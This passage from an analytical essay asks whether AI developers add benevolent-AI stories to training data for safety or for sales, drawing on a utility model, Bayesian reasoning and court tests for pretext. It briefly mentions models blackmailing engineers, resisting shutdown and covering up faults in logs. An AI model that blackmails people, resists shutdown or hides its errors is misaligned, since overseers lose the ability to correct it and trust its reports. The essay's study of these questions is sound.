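But the OpenAI result points the other way, probably because the later training rewarded different things. In Anthropic's experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the lesson of the documents, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in subjects like mathematics and code. Baines and colleagues also found that the charter had only a faint effect after reinforcement learning on decisions that fitted either motive. Later training seems to preserve these effects when it rewards the same behaviour and let them fade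 when it rewards something else. This supports AI Futures Project's view, since the group expects training to include more rewards for solving hard problems.

Developers can also train for good character in post-training. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved an OpenAI model's conduct across dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects of the training and held up under adversarial pressure. Nobody has published a fair comparison between this method and training on stories about good AIs, so the result doesn't show that such stories are useless. But it does mean developers can't claim that the stories are the only way to get a well-behaved model.

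The sceptics say that if self-fulfilling misalignment turned out to be real, developers could leave the scary scenarios out of the training data or add a million stories about AIs behaving well, but they object to asking people to stop writing about the danger.

### Which texts have support

The evidence is strongest for documents in which an AI could gain from misconduct, considers it, and decides against it for a stated reason. These documents produced a large effect in a controlled experiment with public data. In a larger model, the effect remained on similar questions but disappeared when the model worked on tasks by itself. A developer who adds such documents has a reasonable hypothesis and decent evidence for it, but should be modest about how much they will achieve.

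Anthropic's tests, which didn't resemble the training documents, support using documents about a model's own principles together with stories that show an AI living by them. This evidence comes from one company working on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may not get the same results. The independent test with the charter also found an effect, but it was easy to overturn. Conversations in which an AI gives careful ethical advice worked best for their size, though they belong to post-training and contain very little praise of AI.

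Some evidence from small models supports filtering on its own. Filtering adds little once a developer has included good examples, and it removes discussion of misconduct that may be useful to the model later.

Stories in which an AI is merely kind have produced one poor result, in small models, and nobody has tested Anthropic's suggestion that they might be enough. None of these experiments tried text that only praises AI, such as the story of the clinic where everyone loves the new assistant. Anthropic's remark doesn't cover such text either, because it was about kind and ethical conduct, and being popular with the staff is evidence of neither. Text like this contains no temptation, no reasoning and no mention of anything an AI might do wrong, so it lacks every ingredient that the successful documents had.

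## How one change to the data can serve both safety and sales

Suppose a developer adds a million documents to its training data like the invented news item about the hospital scheduler, which could have edited its own error log but left it alone. If the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is even partly right, the model learns to expect that an AI in this position leaves the log alone. When a customer later gives the model access to its servers and the model has a chance to cover up a fault, it is more likely to report it.

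The same documents may also change how the model talks about AI. A nurse who asks whether she can trust the new scheduling software may get a warmer answer than a model trained on ordinary web text would give. A purchasing manager trying the product before buying it, or an official asking for help drafting a rule on AI in hospitals, may also get a warmer answer.

Good behaviour also helps AI companies sell their products. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors in its filing to go public that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. So the company has a financial stake in the reputation of AI in general as well as in Claude's. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) describes Anthropic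 as the "safety-conscious alternative" that is winning over developers and corporate customers. If that is accurate, safety is part of Anthropic's appeal to customers.

Few people would object to a developer making money because its model behaves better, since customers get a safer product. People are more likely to be suspicious of how the model talks about AI. It could learn to reassure a nurse about software she shouldn't trust, and she would have no easy way to tell.

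But there isn't much evidence that curated text has this effect. Models do seem to favour AI when they give advice. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for open-ended advice on investments, courses of study, careers and startups. AI appeared in most of the lists, usually in first place. In a salary test, changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the model's estimate by about 10 percent. These answers would please a company that sells AI, but the experiments measured only the answers, so they can't show what caused the bias. Ordinary web text, which is full of excitement about AI careers and startups, could have produced it without any curation by developers.

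There is also slight evidence that the best-supported documents don't make a model much sunnier. Tice and colleagues gave their base models a standard personality questionnaire. The model trained with good-AI documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the one trained on ordinary text, but the models barely differed on broad traits such as agreeableness and extraversion. The researchers suggest that documents about high-stakes choices may have a fairly narrow effect on general personality. The questionnaire didn't cover the merits of AI, so it could have missed a shift in how the model talks about AI. Their finished assistants were also slightly less capable, which is a commercial drawback.

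### Danger as advertising

Some critics think developers make money by frightening people. If they are right, a developer who wanted sales would have a reason to keep stories about murderous computers in the training data, and removing them would look like giving up sales for safety.

The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that companies publish system cards voluntarily, and suggests that they include alarming stories because a frightened public marvels at what the product can do. Its example is a story in OpenAI's card for GPT-4 that omits the human prompts and interventions involved. Futurism accuses Anthropic of turning Claude's blackmail into hype, on the theory that a bigger threat makes the solution easier to sell.

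The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls AI companies' warnings about their own technology "doom trolling" and compares them to Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames. He thinks companies that believe their warnings should stop building, and that those that don't are profiting from the anxiety of millions. He treats the argument that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway as an excuse. Sometimes it is, but a developer can sincerely believe both that argument and that the danger is real. A commenter under his post adds that fossil fuel companies went to great lengths to hide a grave risk.

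The argument that portraying AI as dangerous helps sell it has some force for investors but much less for everyone else. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes talk of immense and dangerous power as an effective message for fundraising but "a scary pitch to consumers", and cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26 percent viewed AI positively. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also seems to dislike the publicity. Angelo (2026) quotes him complaining about predictions of "extreme things that are going to happen" that haven't come true.

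The kind of danger a company advertises also matters. Some customers will pay for a model that finds software vulnerabilities better than nearly any human, because it sounds powerful, but a model that blackmails its user sounds like a bad purchase. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic names blackmail and resistance to shutdown among the risks of its models. The filing isn't good evidence of marketing, because companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter notes in the same article.

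Most importantly, the critics are talking about what companies publish, whereas portrayal curation affects what the model says and does. A company could alarm investors with a system card and still want its chatbot to reassure the nurse. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. So benevolent-AI text is more likely to help a company commercially than to hurt it, but the gain is uncertain and probably smaller than a suspicious reader would assume.

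### Five possible motives

Curation that serves both safety and sales is dual-motive curation, whatever the developer's reason for it. The developer's actual reason could fall into any of five cases, which the table sorts by what the developer would have done if the text had brought no commercial gain. Courts ask a related question when they examine a stated reason for a decision.

| Case | What moved the developer | Would it have added the text without the commercial gain? |
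|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | The expected safety gain | Yes |
| Both present, safety sufficient | Both gains, though safety would have been enough | Yes |
| Both present, sales necessary | Both gains, and safety would not have been enough | No |
| Pretext | The commercial gain, with safety as the public explanation | No |
| Sincere belief shaped by interest | A safety gain it honestly believes in, partly because the belief pays | Yes, but it might never have formed the belief |

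Companies probably rarely act for safety alone, because nearly everything a company does to its product affects sales. Researchers who give their models away, as Tice and colleagues did, come closest to having safety as their only motive.

A developer for whom safety is a sufficient motive can still be pleased about the money. Whether safety is sufficient depends partly on how much work or delay the curation involves. A developer needs only a small share of good-AI documents and can add them late, so even a moderate concern for safety is enough to justify the precaution. If it delayed a release by six months, many of the same people, with the same motives, would need a commercial reason as well, and the decision would move into the case where sales are necessary.

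People who are suspicious of developers' safety claims usually suspect pretext. Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, argues that something close to it is normal in the industry. He studied the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have published about fine-tuning, looking mainly at how they deal with racist and sexist output, and concludes that developers justify their guard rails as safety but primarily intend them to protect the product's commercial viability. He also shows how broad the word "safety" can be. For organisations that use AI commercially, it includes brand risk, such as a McDonald's chatbot recommending Burger King. A developer could therefore honestly say that it did something for safety when it meant protecting the company.

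Zajko argues convincingly that guardrails against racist output benefit companies commercially. Microsoft had to withdraw its Tay chatbot in 2016 after users got it to produce such output, and no company wants to repeat that. He is less convincing that companies build the guardrails for commercial reasons, because a company that sincerely objected to racist output would have built much the same ones. His article is also about bias rather than the portrayal of AI, so it is at most an analogy for portrayal curation. The analogy is useful mainly because in both cases a commercial benefit doesn't prove a commercial motive.

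Commercial interest can shape what a developer's staff sincerely believe about safety. They might ask for another experiment when a result is unwelcome but accept the first result when it is welcome. Their emails could then all be about safety, and everyone who wrote them could be sincere. An outsider who looks only for hypocrisy will clear this developer, even if the curated text does nothing for safety.

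### A model of the choice

A little algebra shows why the decision to curate says so little about the motive. Let x be a data mix, meaning a particular selection of training text. Let S(x) be the safety gain from that mix and C(x) the commercial gain. Let w be a number between 0 and 1 for the weight that the developer puts on safety. The developer picks the x that maximises

w·S(x) + (1−w)·C(x)

A developer with w = 1 cares only about safety, and one with w = 0 cares only about sales. Suppose each can choose from three mixes, with invented scores.

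| Data mix | Safety gain S | Commercial gain C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about hard choices | 8 | 7 |
| Ordinary text plus stories that only praise AI | 1 | 6 |

If a developer gives safety a weight of w and sales a weight of 1−w, the hard-choice documents score 8w + 7(1−w), or 7 + w, and the praise stories score w + 6(1−w), or 6 − 5w. The hard-choice documents score higher for every w from 0 to 1, so a developer who cares only about safety and one who cares only about sales would both add them. An outsider therefore can't tell the two developers apart by this choice.

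The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose one mix, x*, has both the highest safety gain and the highest commercial gain, as it must when S and C rise together. Then S(x) ≤ S(x*) and C(x) ≤ C(x*) for every other mix x. If we multiply the first inequality by w and the second by 1−w, neither of which is negative, and add them, we find that the total for x can't exceed the total for x* for any w.

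Adding a cost to the model brings back the five cases. Suppose adding either kind of text costs 2 on the same scale. For a developer with w = 0.5, the safety part of the score is 0.5 × 8 = 4, which exceeds the cost, so safety is sufficient. With w = 0.2, the safety part is only 1.6, and the developer adds the documents only because the sales part contributes another 5.6, so sales are necessary. At w = 0, the developer still adds the documents, and any safety reason it gives is a pretext. All three developers release the same AI model.

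An outsider can learn about w only when the option with the higher S has the lower C. Suppose buyers dislike the hard-choice documents, perhaps because a model trained on them talks too readily about how an AI could deceive its operators. The documents' commercial gain drops from 7 to 3, and nothing else changes. Before the cost, which is the same for both options, they now score 8w + 3(1−w), or 3 + 5w, against 6 − 5w for the praise stories. The scores are equal at w = 0.3, so a developer adds the hard-choice documents if its w is higher than that and the praise stories if it is lower.

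Even then, the choice only shows which side of 0.3 w is on, so a developer at 0.35 and one at 1 make the same choice. The figure 0.3 depends on the units someone chose for S and C, so it doesn't measure virtue. A company also doesn't have a single w. The safety team may want the documents for one reason and the sales team for another, and the company may decide without anyone having to say which reason mattered more.

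The experiments suggest one case where safety and commercial motives would favor different data. The novels with a cheerful AI companion did poorly on safety but might well be better for sales than the hard-choice documents, though nobody has measured that.

Zajko gives an example from image generation, where the stated goal was fair representation. OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3 compared portraits of a veterinarian before and after the company tuned the system against bias, and the later portraits were more varied in age and race. Google then faced a public row over its own diversity tuning, which had produced images of multiracial Nazis, and stopped Gemini from generating images of people for months. In August 2024 Zajko ran OpenAI's veterinarian prompt 40 times and got racially uniform results like the "before" pictures. He thinks OpenAI had a method for the problem and chose not to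 use it as announced, though he can't confirm the reason. If he is right, OpenAI's stated goal stayed the same, but its behaviour changed with its commercial interests.

A serious weakness of the model is that developers act on the safety gain they believe in, which may differ from the true one. Suppose a developer has convinced itself that the praise stories are worth 9 for safety, although the true figure is 1. If the hard-choice documents still score 8 for safety and 3 for sales, the developer will pick the praise stories at every w, including w = 1. An outsider who knows the true scores would conclude that w is below 0.3 and accuse the developer of cynicism. But the developer may care only about safety and be mistaken, perhaps because the praise stories sell. So when a developer's choice sacrifices safety, an outsider can't tell from the choice alone whether the developer has a low w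 or a belief distorted by commercial interest.

### Weighing one observation at a time

Even where S and C part, a single observation rarely settles the question, so an outsider needs a way to judge how much each one counts. The standard rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable one hypothesis is than another before the new observation, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under the first hypothesis than under the second. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the observation is equally probable under both, so it should not change the odds.

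The sales hypothesis is that the developer would not have added the text without the commercial gain. This covers both pretext and cases where the gain was necessary for the decision. The safety hypothesis is that the developer would have added the text anyway, even if its sincere safety concerns grew out of its commercial interests. The example starts with even odds, and all the probabilities in the table are invented.

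| Observation | Probability if the sales hypothesis is true | Probability if the safety hypothesis is true | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the sales hypothesis so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds benevolent-AI text | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| It says that it did so for safety | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.1 to 1 |
| It keeps the praise stories after its own test finds no safety gain from them | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 8.6 to 1 |

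The decision to add the text has a ratio near 1 because both kinds of developer want to do it. In terms of the model, if every w leads to the same choice, the choice is equally probable under every w. The developer's statement that it acted for safety is also almost no evidence of motive, because the claim is easy to make and both honest and dishonest developers will make it. For the same reason, critics are wrong to treat the statement as evidence of a lie.

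The last observation does help tell the two motives apart. Suppose the developer runs an ablation, training one model with the praise stories and one without to see what the stories contribute. The two models do equally well on a held-out evaluation, a test that the training data was not built to resemble, but the developer keeps the stories in its next model and still describes them as a safety measure. This would be strange if the developer's motive were safety, but unsurprising if it liked how the stories make its model talk. The odds of the sales hypothesis rise to about 8.6 to 1, or a probability of 90 percent.

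The 90 percent depends on the table's 0.05 chance that a safety-motivated developer would keep the stories. Such a developer could have innocent reasons for keeping them. The test might be too weak to detect a small gain, the stories might protect against something it didn't measure, or the team might have frozen the data before the result came in. If reasons like these raise 0.05 to 0.20, the ratio falls from 8 to 2 and the probability drops to about 68 percent. Most of the work in making this estimate is thinking of innocent reasons and judging how common they are.

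The prior odds matter just as much. Someone who knows the developer well and starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the safety hypothesis ends up at about 49 percent on the same evidence. Commercial pressure belongs in the prior. A developer that is about to go public has a stronger motive to reassure people, so it makes sense to start with somewhat higher odds for the sales hypothesis. An outsider who does this shouldn't then count the coming share sale again as new evidence.

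The easiest mistake is to multiply the ratios of observations that depend on each other. Suppose we learn that the developer also kept the praise stories in the training data for its smaller model, released the same month. Giving this a ratio of 8 as well would raise the odds to about 69 to 1, a probability of 99 percent. But both models probably came from the same data pipeline, so one decision would explain both observations. Once we know the large model's data contains the stories, the small model's data almost certainly does too, whether the team was cynical, careless or sincere. The correct ratio compares how probable the second observation is under each hypothesis, given the first. Here that ratio is close to 1, so the odds should stay at roughly 9 to 1.

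People are less likely to notice the same problem when the evidence is weak. Suppose an outsider collects ten interviews in which the developer's executives sound a bit too pleased with their friendly model, and gives each interview a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the ratios gives about 6, which looks like a strong case. But if all ten executives were working from the same briefing notes, the outsider has only one observation, with a ratio of 1.2.

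## How courts and regulators test a stated reason for pretext

Judges and regulators regularly have to decide whether an organisation's stated reason for a decision was the real one, and like critics of AI companies, they can't observe motives directly. Over the past fifty years, American courts have worked out who must produce which evidence, and in what order. European competition authorities mostly avoid the question of motive and ask whether the measure suits its stated purpose. Both methods are useful to anyone asking why a developer added a million stories about well-behaved AI to its training data.

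### The order of proof

Percy Green, a black mechanic, lost his job at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas in a round of layoffs in 1964. Believing the company was racist, he joined a protest in which demonstrators stopped their cars on the roads to the plant during the morning rush. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied, and it turned him down, citing his part in the protests. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the US Supreme Court set out three steps for deciding claims of job discrimination.

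Under McDonnell Douglas v. Green, the worker first shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with similar qualifications. This isn't much evidence, but it rules out the most common innocent explanations, such as the lack of a vacancy. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, and the worker can try to show that this reason is a pretext. The Supreme Court thought it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees whose acts against it were comparably serious. Green lost when his case went back to the lower courts.

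In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Court explained that the employer's step only requires it to produce evidence of a reason, not to convince anyone that the reason was the real one. The burden of persuasion stays with the worker throughout. But an employer that gives no reason loses.

Proving that an employer's stated reason is false doesn't automatically win the case either. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge didn't believe the reasons an employer gave for firing a black correctional officer, but he wasn't convinced that race was the real reason, because personal dislike could also explain the firing. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a judge who disbelieves the stated reason may infer discrimination but doesn't have to. Similarly, if someone proved that an AI developer didn't add its cheerful stories for safety, people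 would naturally suspect it did so to increase sales, but the team might just have wanted a model that writes better fiction.

Many appeals courts also ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, however foolish the reason was. A developer that wrongly but sincerely thought praise of AI made its model safer would pass this test, even if its commercial interests had led it to that belief.

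Courts still use the three steps. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a worker from a majority group doesn't need extra evidence to get past the first step. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separately to criticise the whole framework as a judicial invention that confuses the lower courts.

### When both motives are real

An Ohio school board gave two reasons for not renewing the contract of Fred Doyle, a teacher without tenure. He had told a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress, and he had made an obscene gesture at two pupils. The Constitution protected only the radio call.

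In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board decided not to rehire a teacher who had called a radio station. The Supreme Court held that the teacher, Doyle, had to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision without the call. Otherwise, a teacher who was already about to lose his job could improve his chances of keeping it by making such a call.

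Under this same-decision test, a court decides whether the legitimate motive was sufficient, the same question that separated the five cases of motive for portrayal curation. The Court also put the burden of proof on the board. The board had the files and knew how it usually treated rude teachers, so it was in the best position to prove what would have happened.

*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) extended this approach to sex discrimination. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at the accounting firm. She had helped win a government contract worth about $25 million, but the firm put off her candidacy. Some partners complained that she was harsh with staff, which was a legitimate concern. One wanted her to take "a course at charm school", and the partner who explained the decision to her advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. Most of the justices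 agreed that once Hopkins proved that sex played a part, the firm had to prove it would have made the same decision anyway.

Four of the justices added that a company can't rely on a good reason that didn't motivate it at the time. This matters for AI because the research is so new. A developer that added cheerful stories about AI to its training data in 2024 can't claim that experiments published in 2026 were its reason, however well they support the decision.

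Congress changed the rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the revised law, a worker who proves that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor in an employer's decision has proved a violation, even if the employer would have made the same decision without it. If the employer proves this, a court can still order it to change its practices and pay legal fees, but can't award damages or the job. In *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), the Supreme Court held that workers can prove a mixed motive with circumstantial evidence.

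For other claims, the Court has kept the burden of proof on the worker. *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) requires a worker who alleges age discrimination to prove that the employer wouldn't have made the decision but for the worker's age. *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) applies the same standard to retaliation claims.

So the same mixture of motives can violate one statute but not another. Critics of AI developers should decide which standard they are using. If any sales motive is enough to fail, nearly every commercial developer fails, and the accusation is almost uninformative. The same-decision test is harder to apply but can distinguish between developers.

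### A reason made to order

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Several states and advocacy groups sued, fearing that the question would discourage immigrant households from responding.

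*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the most useful ruling for thinking about portrayal curation, because the Supreme Court accepted the measure and rejected the explanation. The Census Bureau had recommended getting citizenship data from existing government records, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reasonably prefer to add a citizenship question to the census, since both options had drawbacks. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the record showed that he had begun taking steps toward the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His staff tried to get Homeland Security and the immigration courts' office to request the data, and then Ross contacted the Attorney General himself. The Justice Department's eventual letter drew heavily on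 material from Ross's staff, and the department declined to meet when the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting better data.

Five justices concluded that the voting rights explanation was contrived and sent the decision back. The government dropped the question a few weeks later.

Roberts wrote that a court can't reject an agency's reason just because the agency may also have had unstated reasons. Officials come into office with policies they want and look for legal support for them. The Court rejected the explanation because it didn't match what the officials had done. Similarly, a developer's safety explanation would be discredited if the sales team had ordered the documents and then asked the safety team to request them, but not if the safety team was simply pleased that its documents would also help sales.

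Justice Thomas, in dissent, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He worried that opponents of almost any policy could now search for evidence of hidden motives. The worry is fair for AI developers too, because a critic with enough of a company's internal emails can make most of its decisions look cynical.

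### Kodak's repair business

When a company shuts out competitors, antitrust courts judge its stated reasons, which are usually about quality or protecting customers. Kodak repaired the photocopiers it sold, and so did independent firms. In the mid-1980s Kodak stopped selling spare parts to the independents and sold them only to machine owners who used its repair service or did their own repairs.

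In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak said it restricted independent repair companies' access to parts to protect the quality of its service, control its parts inventory, and stop those companies from profiting from its investments. The Supreme Court found enough doubt about each justification for a trial. Kodak argued that customers might blame its machines for breakdowns caused by bad repairs. But it let customers repair their own machines, and elsewhere in the case it argued that these customers were sophisticated enough to work out the lifetime cost of a photocopier. The inventory argument was also weak, because the number of parts Kodak needed depended on how often the machines broke, not on who fixed them.

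Kodak lost at trial. On appeal it relied on its patents and copyrights, which normally entitle a company to refuse to sell. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 1997 that this was presumably a valid reason, but thought the jury would probably have found it a pretext. Kodak's parts manager had testified that patents didn't cross his mind when the policy began, and patents covered only 65 of the thousands of parts. In a 2000 case about Xerox, another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, refused to look into a patent holder's motives at all. Judges disagree about whether a motive should matter when a company has a right to do what it did.

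### Apple's privacy prompt

The closest parallel to curation with both safety and commercial motives is App Tracking Transparency, a pop-up prompt on the iPhone. Since April 2021, an app that wants to track a user across other companies' apps and websites has had to show this prompt, which offers the options "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". If the user refuses, Apple withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognise the device. Apple says the prompt protects people from tracking they don't know about.

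Apple also benefits commercially. It sells personalised App Store advertising using data from its own services, which doesn't require the prompt. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), Apple often takes a commission when users pay for apps but generally gets no share of the apps' advertising revenue. It might therefore gain if the prompt pushed apps away from advertising, but the evidence for this is weak. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler found that the prompt raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points.

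Advertising and publishing associations complained to competition authorities in several countries. In *Decision 25-D-02* (2025), France's Autorité de la concurrence fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position. Germany's federal competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), sent Apple a critical preliminary assessment, then closed the case in August 2026 after Apple promised changes.

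Both authorities accepted Apple's privacy aim. The French authority had no objection to the prompt in principle and said it was likely to benefit users' privacy. Andreas Mundt, the president of the German authority, said Apple is allowed to protect its users more than the law requires. PPC Land reports that the German data protection authorities also approved of the prompt as policy, though they didn't think the law required it.

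Apple argued that the prompt was necessary to fix a market failure, because users had too little control over hidden tracking. The French authority found this argument "especially questionable" because the prompt didn't contain the information that French law requires for valid consent. Apple also didn't let publishers add that information, so they had to show a second window that asked for much the same permission. The German authority never ruled on necessity, because its case ended before a final finding.

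The main point against Apple on proportion was that it could easily have fixed its prompt. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, advised that a marginal change would let the prompt collect valid consent while keeping its protection for users. Apple didn't make the change, and the Autorité de la concurrence called this a deliberate choice. The double window also favored refusal, since users had to agree twice but could refuse once. Publishers reported that 65 to 83 percent of users consented in the publishers' own windows and 35 to 47 percent in Apple's. Apple put its own figure at 50 to 60 percent and attributed any harm to consumers' choices. The German authority objected only to the prompt's design, not its existence. The agreed changes let publishers combine the two requests and use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of the one or two sentences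 Apple had prescribed.

Both authorities objected most strongly to how Apple treated itself. Until September 2021, Apple didn't ask for consent to personalise advertising in its own store, and the CNIL later fined it for this. It then introduced a single consent window for its own advertising, while rival apps still needed two. The German authority said in its preliminary assessment that other companies' apps might show up to four consent dialogues, while Apple's showed at most two. It also thought the wording steered users toward accepting Apple's request and refusing everyone else's. Nick Heer, a blogger quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), points out that the refuse button was at the top of the tracking prompt but at the bottom of Apple's own.

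Apple answered that the rule is the same for everyone, because it covers only tracking across companies, which Apple said it doesn't do. The French authority replied that a company that combines its own data isn't always less of a privacy risk, and that Apple knows almost exactly who its users are because they log in to its services. It added that only about 20 percent of users agree to Apple's own window, fewer than agree to the tracking prompt. This suggests that users mind Apple's use of their data too, but it also makes it harder to believe that Apple's window was good at steering them to agree.

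Apple complained that the French investigators had reversed the burden of proof by making it show that the prompt was necessary and proportionate. The authority answered that it uses those two criteria itself to establish whether a practice is unfair. The company bears the burden of proof only if it then claims an objective justification. Germany's law on the largest digital companies also makes them prove that their conduct is justified.

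Both authorities compared the prompt with its stated aim and with Apple's treatment of itself. Neither decided whether Apple sincerely cares about privacy, and the comparison didn't require them to. The Next Web's *Apple bows to Germany and rewrites its tracking-consent rules* describes Apple's stated reasons as lining up "a little too neatly" with its commercial interests, but accepts that the prompt can be both a privacy measure and a commercial one. That seems right, since Apple could have believed in the prompt and still designed it carelessly for rivals and leniently for itself.

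Apple has appealed against the French fine. A Paris court refused in January 2026 to suspend the prompt in the meantime, according to MLex's *Apple avoids temporary French suspension of App Tracking Transparency system* (2026). One of the complainants, the online advertising association SRI (2026), protested that Apple had changed nothing and seemed to think paying the fine was enough. The appeal court had not ruled on the merits by April 2026, the date of the latest entry on the tracking page *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*. Italy fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 over the same double request.

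The German case is over, but accounts of how it ended differ. ZAW, one of the complainants, announced in *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026) that the authority had found an infringement. PPC Land reports that the case ended without a fine or a finding of infringement, and that Apple rejected the authority's assessment. That fits a case that closed on Apple's promises. Apple still considers the old prompt clear and effective, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. It has four months to make the changes, and a trustee will monitor them for seven years.

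Apple has since published the new version. According to appgefahren's *Apple lockert Tracking-Regeln für Apps in der EU*, developers can use it in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, the prompt no longer contains the word "track", and the buttons now just mean "Allow" and "Reject". Apple could evidently have offered a more neutral prompt all along, as the CNIL had advised.

### Five signs of pretext

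These cases have five warning signs in common, and each has a counterpart in portrayal curation.

One sign of pretext is a poor fit between the reason and the measure, as with Kodak's inventory argument or a consent prompt that didn't collect valid consent. The fit would be poor if a developer said its added text teaches the model to resist temptation, but the text consisted of passages like the one about the clinic where everybody loves the new assistant. A developer whose stories showed an AI behaving kindly would have a better defence, because researchers aren't sure what makes such stories work.

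Another sign of pretext is that a developer passed over a less self-serving alternative. The CNIL told Apple about such an alternative, and the Census Bureau offered one to Ross. In curation, the obvious alternative is the ethical advice conversations that did well in Anthropic's tests. A developer that had tried such conversations, found them effective and still chose flattering stories for its safety data would need to explain why. Passing over an alternative is weak evidence if the developer didn't know about it, or if it was much more expensive or less effective.

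The Supreme Court told Green to look for unequal application of the stated rule, and the German case against Apple centered on it. In curation, the equivalent is filtering or generating data in a way that favors the developer's own models over rivals'. Suppose a developer says that stories of AI misconduct teach models to misbehave, and it filters out reports of its own model blackmailing an engineer but keeps similar reports about rivals' models. This could have a safety reason, since a model may learn more from text about itself than from text about other AIs. It is much harder to think of a safety reason for generating new stories in which rivals' models behave badly and the developer's own model never does.

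Explanations that change over time are also suspicious. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), prosecutors in a Georgia murder trial had given shifting reasons for removing black people from the jury, and the Supreme Court treated the shifts as a sign of pretext. Kodak's reliance on its patents also came late. A developer might call its stories a safety measure at launch, say after an unfavourable test that they make the model more helpful, and then tell a journalist that users prefer a positive tone. But researchers should change their explanations when they get new results, and staff in different departments will describe the same data differently. Shifting reasons are more worrying when each new one appears just after someone has refuted the last and the data never changes.

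The strongest sign of pretext is a record that contradicts the stated reason. In the census case, the record showed a search for a department willing to request the question. In *Foster*, prosecutors had highlighted the names of black jurors in green on their list. For an AI developer, the record might be an email asking the safety team to write a justification for stories that marketing had already ordered, or a planning document that lists how warmly the model talks about AI as the only measure of the stories' success. Such documents can have innocent explanations, but these are rarer. But an email from one enthusiastic marketing manager doesn't show why the company made its decision, because the safety team may have wanted the stories too.

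The other four signs often come from a single decision. A developer that favors praise over hard choices will probably show both a poor fit and a neglected alternative, which should then count as one observation.

### Powers that outsiders don't have

In the census case, more than 12,000 pages of internal material entered the record because the government was being sued. Ross had given a tidy account in his original memo, in which the Justice Department asked and he considered the request. Foster got the prosecutors' notes years after his trial through Georgia's open records law, which doesn't cover a private company's files. Kodak's parts manager admitted under oath that he hadn't been thinking about patents. The French authority could demand consent rates from publishers and compare them with Apple's.

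Most people who want to know why an AI developer changed its training data have no such powers. They usually see only what the developer publishes and what its model says. Poor fit and unequal application are the easiest signs for them to look for, though even these require some knowledge of the data. They may notice changes in the developer's public explanations, but they will rarely learn which alternatives it rejected and will almost never see the internal record.

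Courts can also assign the burden of proof, which decides the case when the evidence is evenly balanced. If nobody could tell whether the school board would have kept Doyle, the board would lose. This is fair partly because the board could have produced its files and knew it would lose if it didn't. A developer that ignores a blogger's questions loses nothing and may have an ordinary reason, such as a policy of never discussing training data, so its silence is much weaker evidence than an employer's silence in court.

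A court that requires a developer to prove its good faith can also compel it to produce evidence. Outside critics can't, and if they required the same proof, nearly every developer would fail, including those with nothing to hide. Presuming a developer innocent until someone proves otherwise is the opposite mistake, because the proof is probably in files that only the developer can open. Unlike a judge, an outsider doesn't have to reach a verdict and can leave the question open when the evidence is evenly balanced.

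## What the composition of the data can show

Outsiders rarely see a developer's emails, but they can sometimes read its training data or estimate parts of it. The data can show how much of the added text has a plausible safety use, though not what anyone was thinking. A developer that calls all the added text a safety measure will have trouble explaining any that has no plausible safety use.

### Sorting the texts

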